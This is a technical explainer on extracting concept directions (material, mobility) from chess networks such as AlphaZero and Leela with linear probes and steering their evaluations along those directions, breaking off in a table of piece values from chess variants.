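# Steering chess value networks along probe-derived concept directions

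## What does it mean to steer a chess network along a concept?

Steering changes what a neural network computes without retraining it. As the network processes an input, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called its activation. A researcher adds a chosen vector to the activation at one layer, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and measures how the output changes. In a chess network, the chosen vector can represent a concept from chess teaching, such as material balance (which side has the more valuable pieces) or mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The output can be the network's evaluation, its estimate of how the game will end.

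One source of such vectors is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict a concept while leaving the chess network unchanged. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) fitted probes throughout AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and could predict many human concepts from its layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network's evaluation depends on it. For example, their simplest concept, a count of one side's material, can be predicted from the raw input and from every layer at every point in training, even early on, when the network's evaluation has little to do with chess. The input lists the pieces, so a probe can add them up whether or not any later layer does.

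McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, so a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. The usual remedy is to intervene, but intervening on the board is awkward because chess concepts are interdependent. Removing a knight changes material, but also mobility, threats and perhaps king safety. McGrath and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to alter the activations from which the probe predicts the concept and see what changes downstream. This would test whether the network uses that part of its activations. They also warn that such an edit may push the network far from anything it computes for real positions and produce incoherent results. Steering along the probe's own weight vector is the simplest edit of this kind. Published experiments on chess networks each cover part of this test, but none appears to cover all of it for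 the effect of steering along material or mobility on the evaluation of a network trained by self-play.

### From the board to an evaluation

AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of 8×8 grids called planes. Twelve planes mark the pieces, one for each of the six piece types on each side, with a 1 where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Two more record repetitions of the position. The input contains these fourteen planes for the current position and each of the seven before it. Seven more planes encode the side to move, castling rights and move counters, for a total of 8 × 14 + 7 = 119 planes.

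The planes then pass through the trunk, the layers that both outputs share. In the version that McGrath and colleagues studied, the trunk has 20 residual blocks. Each block computes a correction with two convolutional layers, which combine every square with its neighbours, and adds the correction to what it received:

zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹))

Here zˡ is the activation after block l, gˡ is the correction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each activation has 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. Because a block adds to its input instead of replacing it, a vector inserted after block 10 can still be present at block 20, though later blocks may amplify or cancel it.

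The trunk's final output feeds two heads. The policy head assigns a probability to each legal move. The value head applies the function tanh at its last step to produce the evaluation v, a number between −1 and 1. Because tanh flattens towards both ends, the same change inside the network moves v a lot in a balanced position but hardly at all in a won one.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the two heads learn. The program starts with random weights and plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. Every simulation follows a line of play into the future, favouring moves that have few visits so far, a high probability from the policy head and high average evaluations further down the line. The search returns a set of move probabilities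 π based on how often it visited each move. When the game ends, its result z is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

in which **p** is the policy head's output, θ stands for the network's weights, and the last term keeps those weights small. The policy head thus learns to imitate the search, while the value head learns to predict results. Search affects the value head only indirectly, by raising the quality of the games. Neither material nor mobility appears anywhere in the loss, so if the evaluation depends on material, it does so because material helped to predict who won.

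### One number or three

A single number cannot distinguish a dead draw from a wild position in which either side may win, since v is 0 in both. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, has therefore used a value head with separate probabilities for win, draw and loss since July 2019, as Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains. The three convert to AlphaZero's scale and to an expected score, with a draw worth half a point:

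v = P(win) − P(loss)

expected score = P(win) + ½ P(draw) = (1 + v) / 2

The project's example output gives probabilities of 39.5% for a win, 32.4% for a draw and 28.1% for a loss, so v = 0.114 and the expected score is 0.557. Keeping all three probabilities is useful for steering because a vector that makes a position sharper without favouring either side would lower the draw probability and leave v unchanged.

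Engines traditionally report evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), a scale that is not linear in winning chances. The Leela Chess Zero project points out that going from one pawn behind to two usually turns a holdable position into a lost one, whereas going from ten behind to eleven makes no difference. A half-pawn rise in evaluation therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed rise in expected score, so reports of steering results need to specify the scale.

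### Three networks

The experiments on steering and probing in chess draw mainly on three networks, which differ in ways that affect how one reads the results.

AlphaZero is the convolutional network just described. The Leela network that most interpretability work uses, T82, is a transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to move information between units called tokens. It has 109 million weights, one token for each of the 64 squares, and a shared trunk with a policy head and a value head on top (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). Its developers trained it on games that an earlier model had played with search, not on its own games, so "self-play network" here refers to where the data came from. The same is true of BT4, a newer and larger Leela network. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), BT4's value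 head learned from the results of such games.

Leela's value heads differ in how they combine information from the 64 squares. In T82, the head reduces each square's 768 numbers to 32, concatenates the results and feeds them to a small network, so it can treat a signal on e4 differently from the same signal on a1. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design, in which the head first averages over all the squares. Adding a vector to one square at the end of that trunk shifts the average by 1/64 of the vector's length, while adding it to every square shifts the average by the full length. Two steering experiments with the same nominal strength can therefore differ by a large factor in their effect on the average, just because they steer different numbers of squares.

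The third network has no self-play in its history. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading conventional engine, score the positions and the legal moves in them. They converted each centipawn score to a win percentage,

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

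and trained transformers of up to 270 million weights to predict which of 128 equal bins the percentage falls into. The expected value over the bins serves as the evaluation. Their main models score a position together with a candidate move, while a smaller variant scores the position alone. Each model has a single output, so there is no separate policy head to compare with.

| | AlphaZero | Leela T82 | Searchless transformer |
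|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 20 convolutional blocks | 15 transformer layers | 16 transformer layers (largest model) |
| Activation | 256 numbers per square | 768 numbers per square | 1,024 numbers per token |
| Target of the evaluation | results of its own games | results of an earlier model's games | Stockfish 16 win percentages |
| Form of the evaluation | one number, −1 to 1 | win, draw, loss | 128 bins of win percentage |
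| Board in the input | turned to the side to move | turned to the side to move | fixed, with a token for the side to move |

The difference in targets matters most. Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a small neural network, whose training data came from an older Stockfish that relied on human chess heuristics. Material and mobility were thus built into the ancestry of the scores that the searchless transformer imitates. If steering along material moves its evaluation, that is a weaker sign of independent discovery than the same result in AlphaZero. (A reader comparing these papers will also find that Ruoss and colleagues list T82 as convolutional. Jenner and colleagues, who took the network apart layer by layer, describe a transformer.)

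### Concept labels from Stockfish 8

A probe needs a label for every position, and labelling a hundred thousand positions by hand is impractical. McGrath and colleagues took many of their labels from Stockfish 8, an older version with a handwritten evaluation function. Silver and colleagues summarise such a function as a weighted sum, v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) lists the features of position s and w their weights. Stockfish 8's function has terms that chess players recognise: material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space, with a total that combines them. Each has a middlegame value, an endgame value and a blend of the two that depends on how far the game has advanced.

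Mobility in this scheme is a score based on the number of squares that a side's pieces attack. Material has two definitions in the literature. Stockfish's material score gives each piece a value that changes with the phase of the game. The simpler count that McGrath and colleagues programmed themselves is

material = pawns + 3 × knights + 3 × bishops + 5 × rooks + 9 × queens

for each side, and the balance is the difference between the sides. The choice has consequences. In the trained AlphaZero network, Stockfish's version becomes harder to predict in the later layers, while the balance by simple count becomes easier. A direction labelled "material" could come from either.

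Stockfish's raw score is also unreliable as a label unless the position is quiet, with no captures or checks pending, because the engine relies on its search to resolve exchanges first. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score had the largest errors. In all twelve where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. The label describes the board before the capture, while AlphaZero's activations apparently already reflect it. A material label taken halfway through an exchange has the same defect.

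### Whose advantage?

Stockfish's total terms give White's score minus Black's. The evaluation in all three networks is from the point of view of the side to move. Suppose White is a rook ahead. The label is positive whoever has the move, but the evaluation should be high when White is to move and low when Black is. To bring the two into line, one multiplies the label by a sign:

c = s × (c_White − c_Black), with s = +1 if White is to move and s = −1 if Black is

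The result is "mine minus the opponent's", the form in which McGrath and colleagues express their concepts.

Omitting this step would do more harm than a little noise would. AlphaZero and Leela receive the board already turned to face the player to move, with the pieces coded as the player's and the opponent's. If White is a rook ahead and has the move, swapping the colours of all the pieces, turning the board round and giving Black the move leaves the piece planes identical but changes the unadjusted label from +5 to −5. A probe fitted to a mixture of such positions has to average the conflicting labels or use some other part of the input that gives the player's colour. Steering along the resulting direction could help White and hurt Black, so the average effect over many positions could be near zero even in a network that depends heavily on material.

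The searchless transformer has a different version of this problem. Its input keeps the board in a fixed orientation and marks the side to move with one token, so the network may well represent "White's material" and "Black's material" in its early layers and convert to the perspective of the player to move only in later ones. A direction that works after the conversion could have the wrong sign for half of all positions before it.

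### The steering operation

Write **h** for the activation at the chosen layer and **u** for the concept direction, scaled to length 1. Steering replaces **h** with

**h′** = **h** + α**u**

and runs the rest of the network on **h′**. The number α is the steering strength. A positive α adds the concept and a negative α subtracts it, while α = 0 gives back the original evaluation. The position on the board stays the same throughout, so any change in the output comes from the added vector.

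In AlphaZero, the natural place to add the direction is between two blocks of the trunk, where McGrath and colleagues also fitted their probes. Each probe takes in all 16,384 activations at once, so the direction has a separate entry for every channel on every square. In Leela, a researcher can add the same 768-number vector to every square, add a different vector to each square, or change only a few squares. Adding a vector in the trunk can affect both the value and policy heads, whereas adding one inside the value head doesn't change the policy.

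The architecture also constrains steering. AlphaZero's activations lie between 0 and 15 because ReLU sets negative values to zero and the network clips large ones. Subtracting a direction can easily produce values outside that range. T82 applies layer normalisation after every sublayer, which rescales each square's activation and can shrink a large added vector along with everything else. Both are examples of the off-distribution problem that McGrath and colleagues raised.

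Whether the evaluation moves at all is a poor test, since a long enough vector in almost any direction will disturb it. Four properties of the change are more informative:

- Sign. Adding "more material for me" should raise the evaluation for the side to move, and subtracting it should lower it. The expected sign is clear for material and mobility, though not for every Stockfish term: when McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from six of them, imbalance received a small negative weight.
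- Size. A shift that corresponds to one extra pawn should change the evaluation about as much as an extra pawn normally does, which requires some way of translating α into pawns.
- Specificity. Steering along material should change what depends on material and leave the rest alone. A random vector of the same length, or a direction for a related concept such as mobility, should not do the same job.
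- Comparison with optimised directions. A researcher can also search directly for the vector that moves the output most. If a probe direction achieves only a sliver of that effect, the probe may have found information that the network stores but barely uses.

Steering along optimised directions has already changed a chess network's choice of move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied puzzles that T82 solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final choice of move. It used gradients, which show how small changes in the activations affect a chosen quantity, to steer the network away from the safer moves favoured by its later layers, and recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. The paper measured this effect on the policy head, which chooses the move, and the value head can disagree with it. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head already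 gave the position after the correct move a higher probability of winning than the position after the policy head's preferred move. Although both heads share one trunk, changing the move by steering does not show that steering would change the evaluation.

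## How is a concept direction extracted from a chess network?

To get the steering vector **u**, a researcher collects positions, labels each one for the concept, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then finds a vector that relates the activations to the labels. Different methods can give very different vectors for the same concept, and some of those vectors may change the network's evaluation while others don't.

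### Sparse regression on AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and computed concept labels and AlphaZero's activations for every position. After removing duplicates, they sampled 100,000 positions to fit the probes for numerical concepts such as material and mobility, 30,000 to tune them and 30,000 to test them. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a side has a pinned knight, they used equal numbers of yes and no positions, which left at least 50,363 positions for fitting. They used human games because AlphaZero's own games change as it learns. With a fixed set of positions, any change in a probe's accuracy over AlphaZero's training must come from the network.

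The probe for a numerical concept predicts c ≈ **w**ᵀ**z** + b, where **z** holds the 16,384 activations after one block. To fit it, they minimised

(1/N) Σₙ (**w**ᵀ**z**ₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ‖**w**‖₁ + λ|b|

The sum is the usual squared prediction error. The L1 norm ‖**w**‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the weights. Penalising it sets most of them to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small fraction of the activations. The number λ controls the strength of the penalty. McGrath and colleagues tried 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 and kept the value that did best on the tuning positions. For yes-or-no concepts, they passed the weighted sum through a sigmoid, which turns it into a probability. The probe direction is **w** scaled to length 1.

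Each probe was fitted for one concept at one block and one saved stage of training, so AlphaZero has no single "material direction". The fully trained network alone has one for every block, and a direction fitted at block 5 may not represent material at block 15.

For numerical concepts, the score of a probe is the share of the concept's variance that it predicts on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

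Here ĉ is the prediction and c̄ is the average label. Perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so random guessing also gives 0. As controls, McGrath and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the network's input, to measure how much AlphaZero's computation added to the score, and replaced the labels with random numbers, to check that a probe with 16,384 inputs could not predict arbitrary labels.

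The L1 penalty makes sense for reading a concept, but it affects the direction in ways that matter for steering. It penalizes the size of a unit's weight, not how much the unit contributes, so if two units carry the same information, the probe favors the one with larger activations because it needs a smaller weight. The penalty can also make the direction depend on particular squares. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is active on the opponent's queen whenever the queen can be captured. A sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where such captures are common. Steering along that direction would activate the channel at all of those squares together, as if there were several queens to capture, and leave the other squares unchanged.

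### What the probes found for material, mobility and total score

Stockfish's total score was surprisingly easy to predict, though r² was very low early in training. It began to climb after 16,000 of the million training steps and levelled off at around 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, r² after ten blocks exceeded 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results across the concepts.

Stockfish's material score becomes harder to read with a linear probe in later blocks. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information for further computation and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, a direction for the score taken from the last block is a weak candidate for steering.

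With the simple piece count, a probe can predict the difference between the sides only after training, although it can read each side's own count straight from the input. This looks impossible at first, since the difference between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The explanation lies in the penalty. To count one side's material from the input, a probe needs a weight of 1 on each of the 48 squares where a pawn can stand, and weights of 3, 3, 5 and 9 on all 64 squares for the other pieces:

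48 × 1 + 64 × (3 + 3 + 5 + 9) = 1,328

At λ = 0.003, counting one side's pieces adds a penalty of about 4 to the objective, and counting both sides' pieces adds about 8. One side's material falls from 39 points at the start of the game to a few in many endgames, so its variance is large and counting the pieces reduces the error by more than the penalty. The material balance usually stays within a few points of zero. If its standard deviation were 2 points, always guessing the average would give a squared error of 4, half the penalty for counting every piece. A probe can therefore recover the balance only where the network has already computed it in a compact form that the probe can read with little total weight. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later blocks contain such a form. This makes a balance direction from a late block more interesting for steering than one from an early block,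 which may only repeat the input.

Their written results on mobility concern the evaluation more than the individual blocks. When they predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from a few of Stockfish's concepts, material began to contribute to the prediction after 16,000 training steps, and mobility, king safety and threats from about 32,000. Many of these concepts also became readable from some blocks at about that time, which is suggestive but again only a correlation.

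### Ranking pairs of positions

A direction can also come from comparisons, without predicting the amount of a concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that they could teach to grandmasters, and tested their method on known concepts beforehand. For a concept that one can judge from a single position, they look for the sparsest vector **v** that gives a higher score to positions with the concept than to positions without it:

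minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻

where **z**⁺ is the activation for a position with the concept and **z**⁻ for one without. This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a standard solver can find the best solution without getting stuck in a merely local one. (As printed, the problem has a trivial answer, because a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm. One can rule this out by requiring a margin, for example **v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ + 1.) Since the constraints only rank positions, the resulting vector has no natural unit. A regression probe for material tells a researcher how far to move for one extra pawn, according to the probe, while this vector doesn't.

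Schut and colleagues labelled positions in two ways. For piece concepts, such as whether a rook is on the board, they took 100 positions with the piece and made 100 counterparts by removing it. For Stockfish concepts, they scored 30,000 positions, treated the top 5% as having the concept and the rest as lacking it, and paired positions from the two groups at random. They then measured how often the constraints held for positions they had not used for fitting. A vector unrelated to the concept would satisfy about half of these constraints.

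| Concept | End of trunk | Value head, first layer | Value head, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces (average) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Stockfish concepts (average) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Material, White minus Black | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mobility, White minus Black | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total, White minus Black | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The bottom three rows use Stockfish's blend of middlegame and endgame values. The trunk ends with 16,384 numbers, while the value head's first layer has 64 and its second has 256. Information about whether a piece is present survives this compression, which is useful to know when steering inside the value head. Schut and colleagues also found that ten examples were often enough to learn a piece concept almost as well as with the full set.

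The first two rows differ partly because of how the pairs were built. When two positions differ only by a rook, the rook is much easier to detect than a slight difference in mobility between two random positions. The 5% threshold also groups positions that just miss it with positions that show no trace of the concept.

The low score for material balance is more surprising, because material predicts the evaluation so strongly. Probes score 1.0 in all three layers for White's mobility and for Black's mobility, but only 0.7 or 0.8 for the difference between them. This is probably because one side's mobility depends heavily on how many pieces are left and how open the position is, and a probe can also predict the phase of the game perfectly. A direction for "White's mobility" could largely be a direction for "many active pieces on the board", which favours neither player. The difference is the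 better label for steering, although it is harder to predict.

The detailed results have one decimal place and contain some odd jumps, so individual entries should be read with caution. For example, the score for White's king safety is 0.0 at the end of the trunk and 1.0 in both layers of the value head. Schut and colleagues then added concept vectors to AlphaZero's activations, but measured the effect on its choice of move, not on its evaluation.

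### Averages instead of probes

The simplest direction requires no fitting at all. One averages the activations over positions with the concept, does the same for positions without it, and subtracts:

**d** = mean(**z** | concept present) − mean(**z** | concept absent)

For a numerical concept, the counterpart of the mean-difference direction is the average change in each activation per unit of the concept, cov(**z**, c) / var(c). Unlike a probe, which combines activations to recover the concept, this calculation measures how activations change with the concept.

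McGrath and colleagues computed something very close to this for a different purpose. To illustrate what single units respond to, they measured the covariance between every activation and every input plane over 1.4 million grandmaster positions. If a feature x is 1 in a fraction p of positions and 0 in the others, then

cov(**z**, x) = p(1 − p) **d**

so dividing their covariances by p(1 − p) would give mean-difference directions for features such as "my rook is on a1".

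Their pictures also show the main weakness of averages, which is that they can pick up features that only correlate with the concept. One first-layer unit, aligned with the square e4, detects a certain pattern of pieces in the surrounding 3×3 area and receives no input from the corners of the board. Yet its activation covaries with rooks on a1 and a8, because the pattern mostly occurs in openings, when the rooks haven't moved yet. A mean-difference direction for "my rook is on a1" would include this unit, so steering along it would also change the input to later layers as if there were an opening pattern around e4.

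Pairs of positions that differ only in the concept, such as the piece pairs of Schut and colleagues, reduce this problem. Averaging **z**⁺ − **z**⁻ over these pairs cancels everything the two positions share and leaves the full effect of removing the piece, which includes lost mobility and threats as well as lost material.

### One vector for the board or one for each square

All of these methods need a decision about the squares. AlphaZero's probes give each square its own weights. In Leela T82, with 768 numbers on each of 64 squares, a probe of this type would have 49,152 weights. One can instead average the activations over the board and fit a single vector of 768. Its score for a position is

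**w**·**h̄** = (1/64) Σₛ **w**·**h**ₛ

where **h**ₛ is the activation on square s. The averaged probe is therefore the same as a full probe whose weights are identical on every square.

Using the same probe weights on every square suits material, because a knight is worth three points wherever it stands and summing the readings over all squares gives the count. But the corresponding way to steer is to add the same vector to every square. This spreads one extra pawn over the board as 1/64 of a pawn per square, including squares that already hold a king or a rook, and no real position produces such activations. A direction with separate weights for each square can put the extra material in a few places, but those places depend on where extra material tended to stand in the data.

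For mobility, a researcher could also label squares instead of positions, fitting one vector to "one of my pieces attacks this square" and adding it only on chosen squares. This requires a network that represents each square separately, as Leela does. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) describes another such network, the human-like Maia-3, which has 64 tokens, one per square, and an output for win, draw and loss.

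Averaging seems to lose little for yes-or-no concepts. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, an earlier transformer that predicts the move a human of a given rating would choose. They averaged its activations into one vector of 1,024 numbers and fitted L1-penalised probes for 172 concepts, including control of squares, king safety and tactical patterns. Mean test accuracy was 96.0% after the first of the model's two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second. Attention may help, since it lets a token carry information about the rest of the board before the activations are averaged.

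### Does an accurate probe point to an important concept?

Two studies of Stockfish's neural network, which is small enough to retrain, give some idea of how well one can choose steering directions by the accuracy of their probes.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, fitted ridge regressions, which penalise squared rather than absolute weights, to the network's input and to its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to predict from the hidden layer. The score more than quadrupled for Stockfish's "winnable" term, which scales down the evaluation of endgames that are hard to win, but barely rose for space. In a separate analysis of how much each concept contributes to predicting the network's evaluation, "winnable" came second only to material, while space was near the bottom. For these two concepts at least, the gain from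 input to hidden layer indicated that contribution better than accuracy alone.

A year later they tested the connection directly. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), trained Stockfish's network once on a full dataset and then six more times, each time leaving out all positions that contained a particular concept. Each restricted network played 9,000 games against the full one. The measure of a concept's importance is the loss in Elo points, the standard unit of playing strength:

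| Concept missing from training | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

They invented the last concept expecting it not to matter, and it didn't. They then used a million positions to fit three kinds of probe to the network's second layer: ridge, decision trees and a small neural network. Probe accuracy had a correlation with Elo loss of 0.69 for the ridge probe and 0.73 for the neural probe. With six concepts, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so neither is firm evidence of a relationship. Accuracy clearly failed to reflect Elo loss for the bishop pair and the knight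 pair, which the probes detected almost equally well even though the loss was twice as large for the bishop pair.

Subtracting the probe's accuracy on the restricted network from its accuracy on the full network worked better. Across concepts, this difference had a correlation of 0.83 with importance for ridge probes and 0.92 for neural probes. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network is popular and takes far less compute, but it did not help. The restricted-network comparison is of limited use for AlphaZero or Leela because it requires retraining the network for each concept.

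Elo loss is an imperfect measure of a concept's importance. Leaving out positions with a queen advantage also leaves out whatever tends to accompany that advantage, as Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge. It also doesn't delete the concept. The network trained without any games in which only one side had a queen on the board still valued the queen at only about half a pawn less than usual, presumably because it had learned the queen's value from other positions, such as those with two queens against one.

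Maia-2 shows even more clearly that a probe can read a concept from a network that does not act on it. Jiao and colleagues selected positions where the network blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. The share of best moves rose from 14.4% at ratings below 1200 to 89.4% at ratings of 1800 to 1999. The accuracy of the concept probes hardly changed, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points across skill levels, and probes fitted at one level also worked at the others. The information a strong player needs was therefore present at every level, but its effect on the move depended on something the probes did not measure.

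Some human-like networks have less constant representations. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that many concepts are easier to decode from networks that imitate stronger players, and that simple concepts are easiest to decode at early layers while complex ones appear at later layers. Maia-2 uses the same weights for every rating, which may be why its probes transfer so well.

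In the searchless transformer, concepts are easiest to detect in the early layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used puzzle positions sorted by strategic theme, such as knight outposts or control of the centre. Linear methods detected the themes with roughly 70% to 85% accuracy in layers 2 to 5 but only 50% to 65% by layer 15. On Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, the accuracy of their sparse vectors dropped by a further 4 to 11 percentage points. The decline with depth supports only the claim that late layers do not hold these themes in a form that a probe can detect from a few hundred examples. Lomasov and colleagues interpret it more broadly, as a drift from human concepts towards an "alien" way of representing chess. Their neural probe, which reads all 79 tokens,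 did worse than the linear ones, while Pálsson and Björnsson's neural probe did best with a million positions. The number of examples probably accounts for much of the difference.

A linear probe can also miss information that the network has. Pálsson and Björnsson trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to represent a chess position with 32 numbers, and it learned to do so almost perfectly. During training, the accuracy of a linear probe for a concept on those 32 numbers peaked and then fell, even though the reconstruction retained or gained information about that concept. AlphaZero's value head has a layer of 64 numbers, so low probe accuracy there is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

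### Why the best direction for reading may be the wrong one for steering

Even a perfect probe can give a useless steering direction. Suppose that a layer has two units, that c is the concept and that n is some other signal, unrelated to c:

x₁ = c + n
x₂ = n
V = x₁ + x₂

V stands for the evaluation, and substituting gives V = c + 2n, so the evaluation rises with the concept. The best probe has the weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = c exactly. Now steer along it by adding α to x₁ and subtracting α from x₂:

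V′ = (x₁ + α) + (x₂ − α) = V

Nothing happens, at any steering strength. A researcher might conclude that the network ignores the concept, which is false.

The probe uses x₂ only to cancel the noise in x₁. When a real position has more of the concept, x₁ rises and x₂ stays the same. The mean-difference direction is therefore (1, 0), the change in average activation from c = 0 to c = 1. Steering along it raises V by α, just as a real increase in c would. Steering along the probe direction raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1, which is the same as raising c by 2 and lowering n by 1. The evaluation gains 2 from the change in c and loses 2 from the change in n.

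In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues described the same problem in the analysis of brain recordings. They called the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal shows up in the measurements a pattern. For a single probe, one can convert the filter **w** into a pattern **a** with the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

**a** = Σ**w** / var(**w**ᵀ**z**)

In the example, this turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). The calculation measures how much each activation changes, on average, when the probe's output rises by 1, so it works for an existing probe without refitting. The two directions coincide only in special cases, such as when all activations vary equally and independently, but activations at neighbouring squares and channels in a chess network are far from independent. Frederik Pahde and colleagues later made the corresponding argument for concept activation vectors (probe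 directions in image classifiers) and proposed using patterns instead. In their AlphaZero experiments, Schut and colleagues add the sparse vector itself, which is a filter.

The L1 penalty sometimes makes the probe direction match the pattern. If n varies little, including x₂ in the probe increases the penalty more than it reduces the error, so x₂ gets zero weight and the probe direction becomes (1, 0). With a weaker penalty or a noisier signal, x₂ gets a nonzero weight. Two researchers who probe the same layer with different values of λ might therefore get different steering results, even if both probes are accurate.

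Patterns and averages have the opposite weakness, because they include everything that accompanies the concept. Suppose now that n is higher by δ on average when the concept is present. The mean-difference direction is then (1 + δ, δ), and steering along it raises V by (1 + 2δ)α, of which only α comes from the concept. In chess, a side that is ahead in material usually also has more mobility and more threats, so an average over ordinary positions will include some of each. The probe (1, −1) still recovers c exactly, and steering along it still leaves V unchanged. Neither direction is calculated from V. The gradient of V is (1, 1), which changes the evaluation more than any other direction of the same length but mixes the concept with the other signal.

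## How far should the evaluation move if the direction is right?

For material, one can calculate in advance how much steering should change the evaluation. The probe converts the length of the steering vector into a number of pawns, which one multiplies by the amount the evaluation usually changes per pawn.

### The first-order prediction

Write the probe's reading as ĉ = **w**·**h** + b. Because the probe is linear, adding α**u** to the activation changes the reading by exactly

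Δĉ = α(**w**·**u**)

The evaluation V depends on the activation in a more complicated way, through all the remaining layers. For a small step, however, its change is approximately

ΔV ≈ α(∇V·**u**)

where the gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each activation. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes it in a single backward pass. Dividing one equation by the other removes α:

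ΔV / Δĉ ≈ (∇V·**u**) / (**w**·**u**)

This ratio is the change in evaluation per unit of the concept. If steering along **u** has the same effect as a real difference in material, the ratio should match β, the slope of the evaluation on material, which a researcher can estimate without steering. If β is 0.3 per pawn, a vector that raises the reading by two pawns should raise the evaluation by about 0.6. If the evaluation rises by only 0.06, the later layers respond a tenth as strongly as expected.

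The gradient varies between positions, since a pawn matters more in a level endgame than during a mating attack. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), which deals with language models, starts from the same expansion and treats the stability of a steering effect as dependent on whether the network responds to the direction consistently across contexts. The ratio's spread across positions is therefore worth reporting along with its average.

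A shortcut is to pass the direction through the output layer and ignore the layers in between. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses it to explain why steering had no effect on factual concepts in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model. The concepts were present there but not aligned with the output. In a chess network, the shortcut makes most sense at the end of the trunk. A vector inserted after AlphaZero's block 10 still has to pass through ten more blocks, which the gradient takes into account and the shortcut ignores.

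### Estimating the slope

McGrath and colleagues estimated how AlphaZero's evaluation depends on material by fitting

v̂ = tanh(**β**·**c** + b)

where **c** holds the differences between the two sides in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They used only positions in which at least one of these differences was not zero. They also minimised the absolute error, because the squared error gave piece weights that were systematically too low. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had come close to the conventional piece values. In their fit to six Stockfish terms, mobility among them, McGrath and colleagues divided each term by its standard deviation, so a weight there is the change inside the tanh for a change of one standard deviation.

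Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, fitted the same kind of formula to the results of games instead of the network's evaluation. They trained AlphaZero on ordinary chess and on nine variants, had it play 10,000 fast games against itself in each, and predicted the results from the piece differences. Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight gave these values:

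| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Torpedo (pawns can always advance two squares) | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways (pawns can also step sideways) | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

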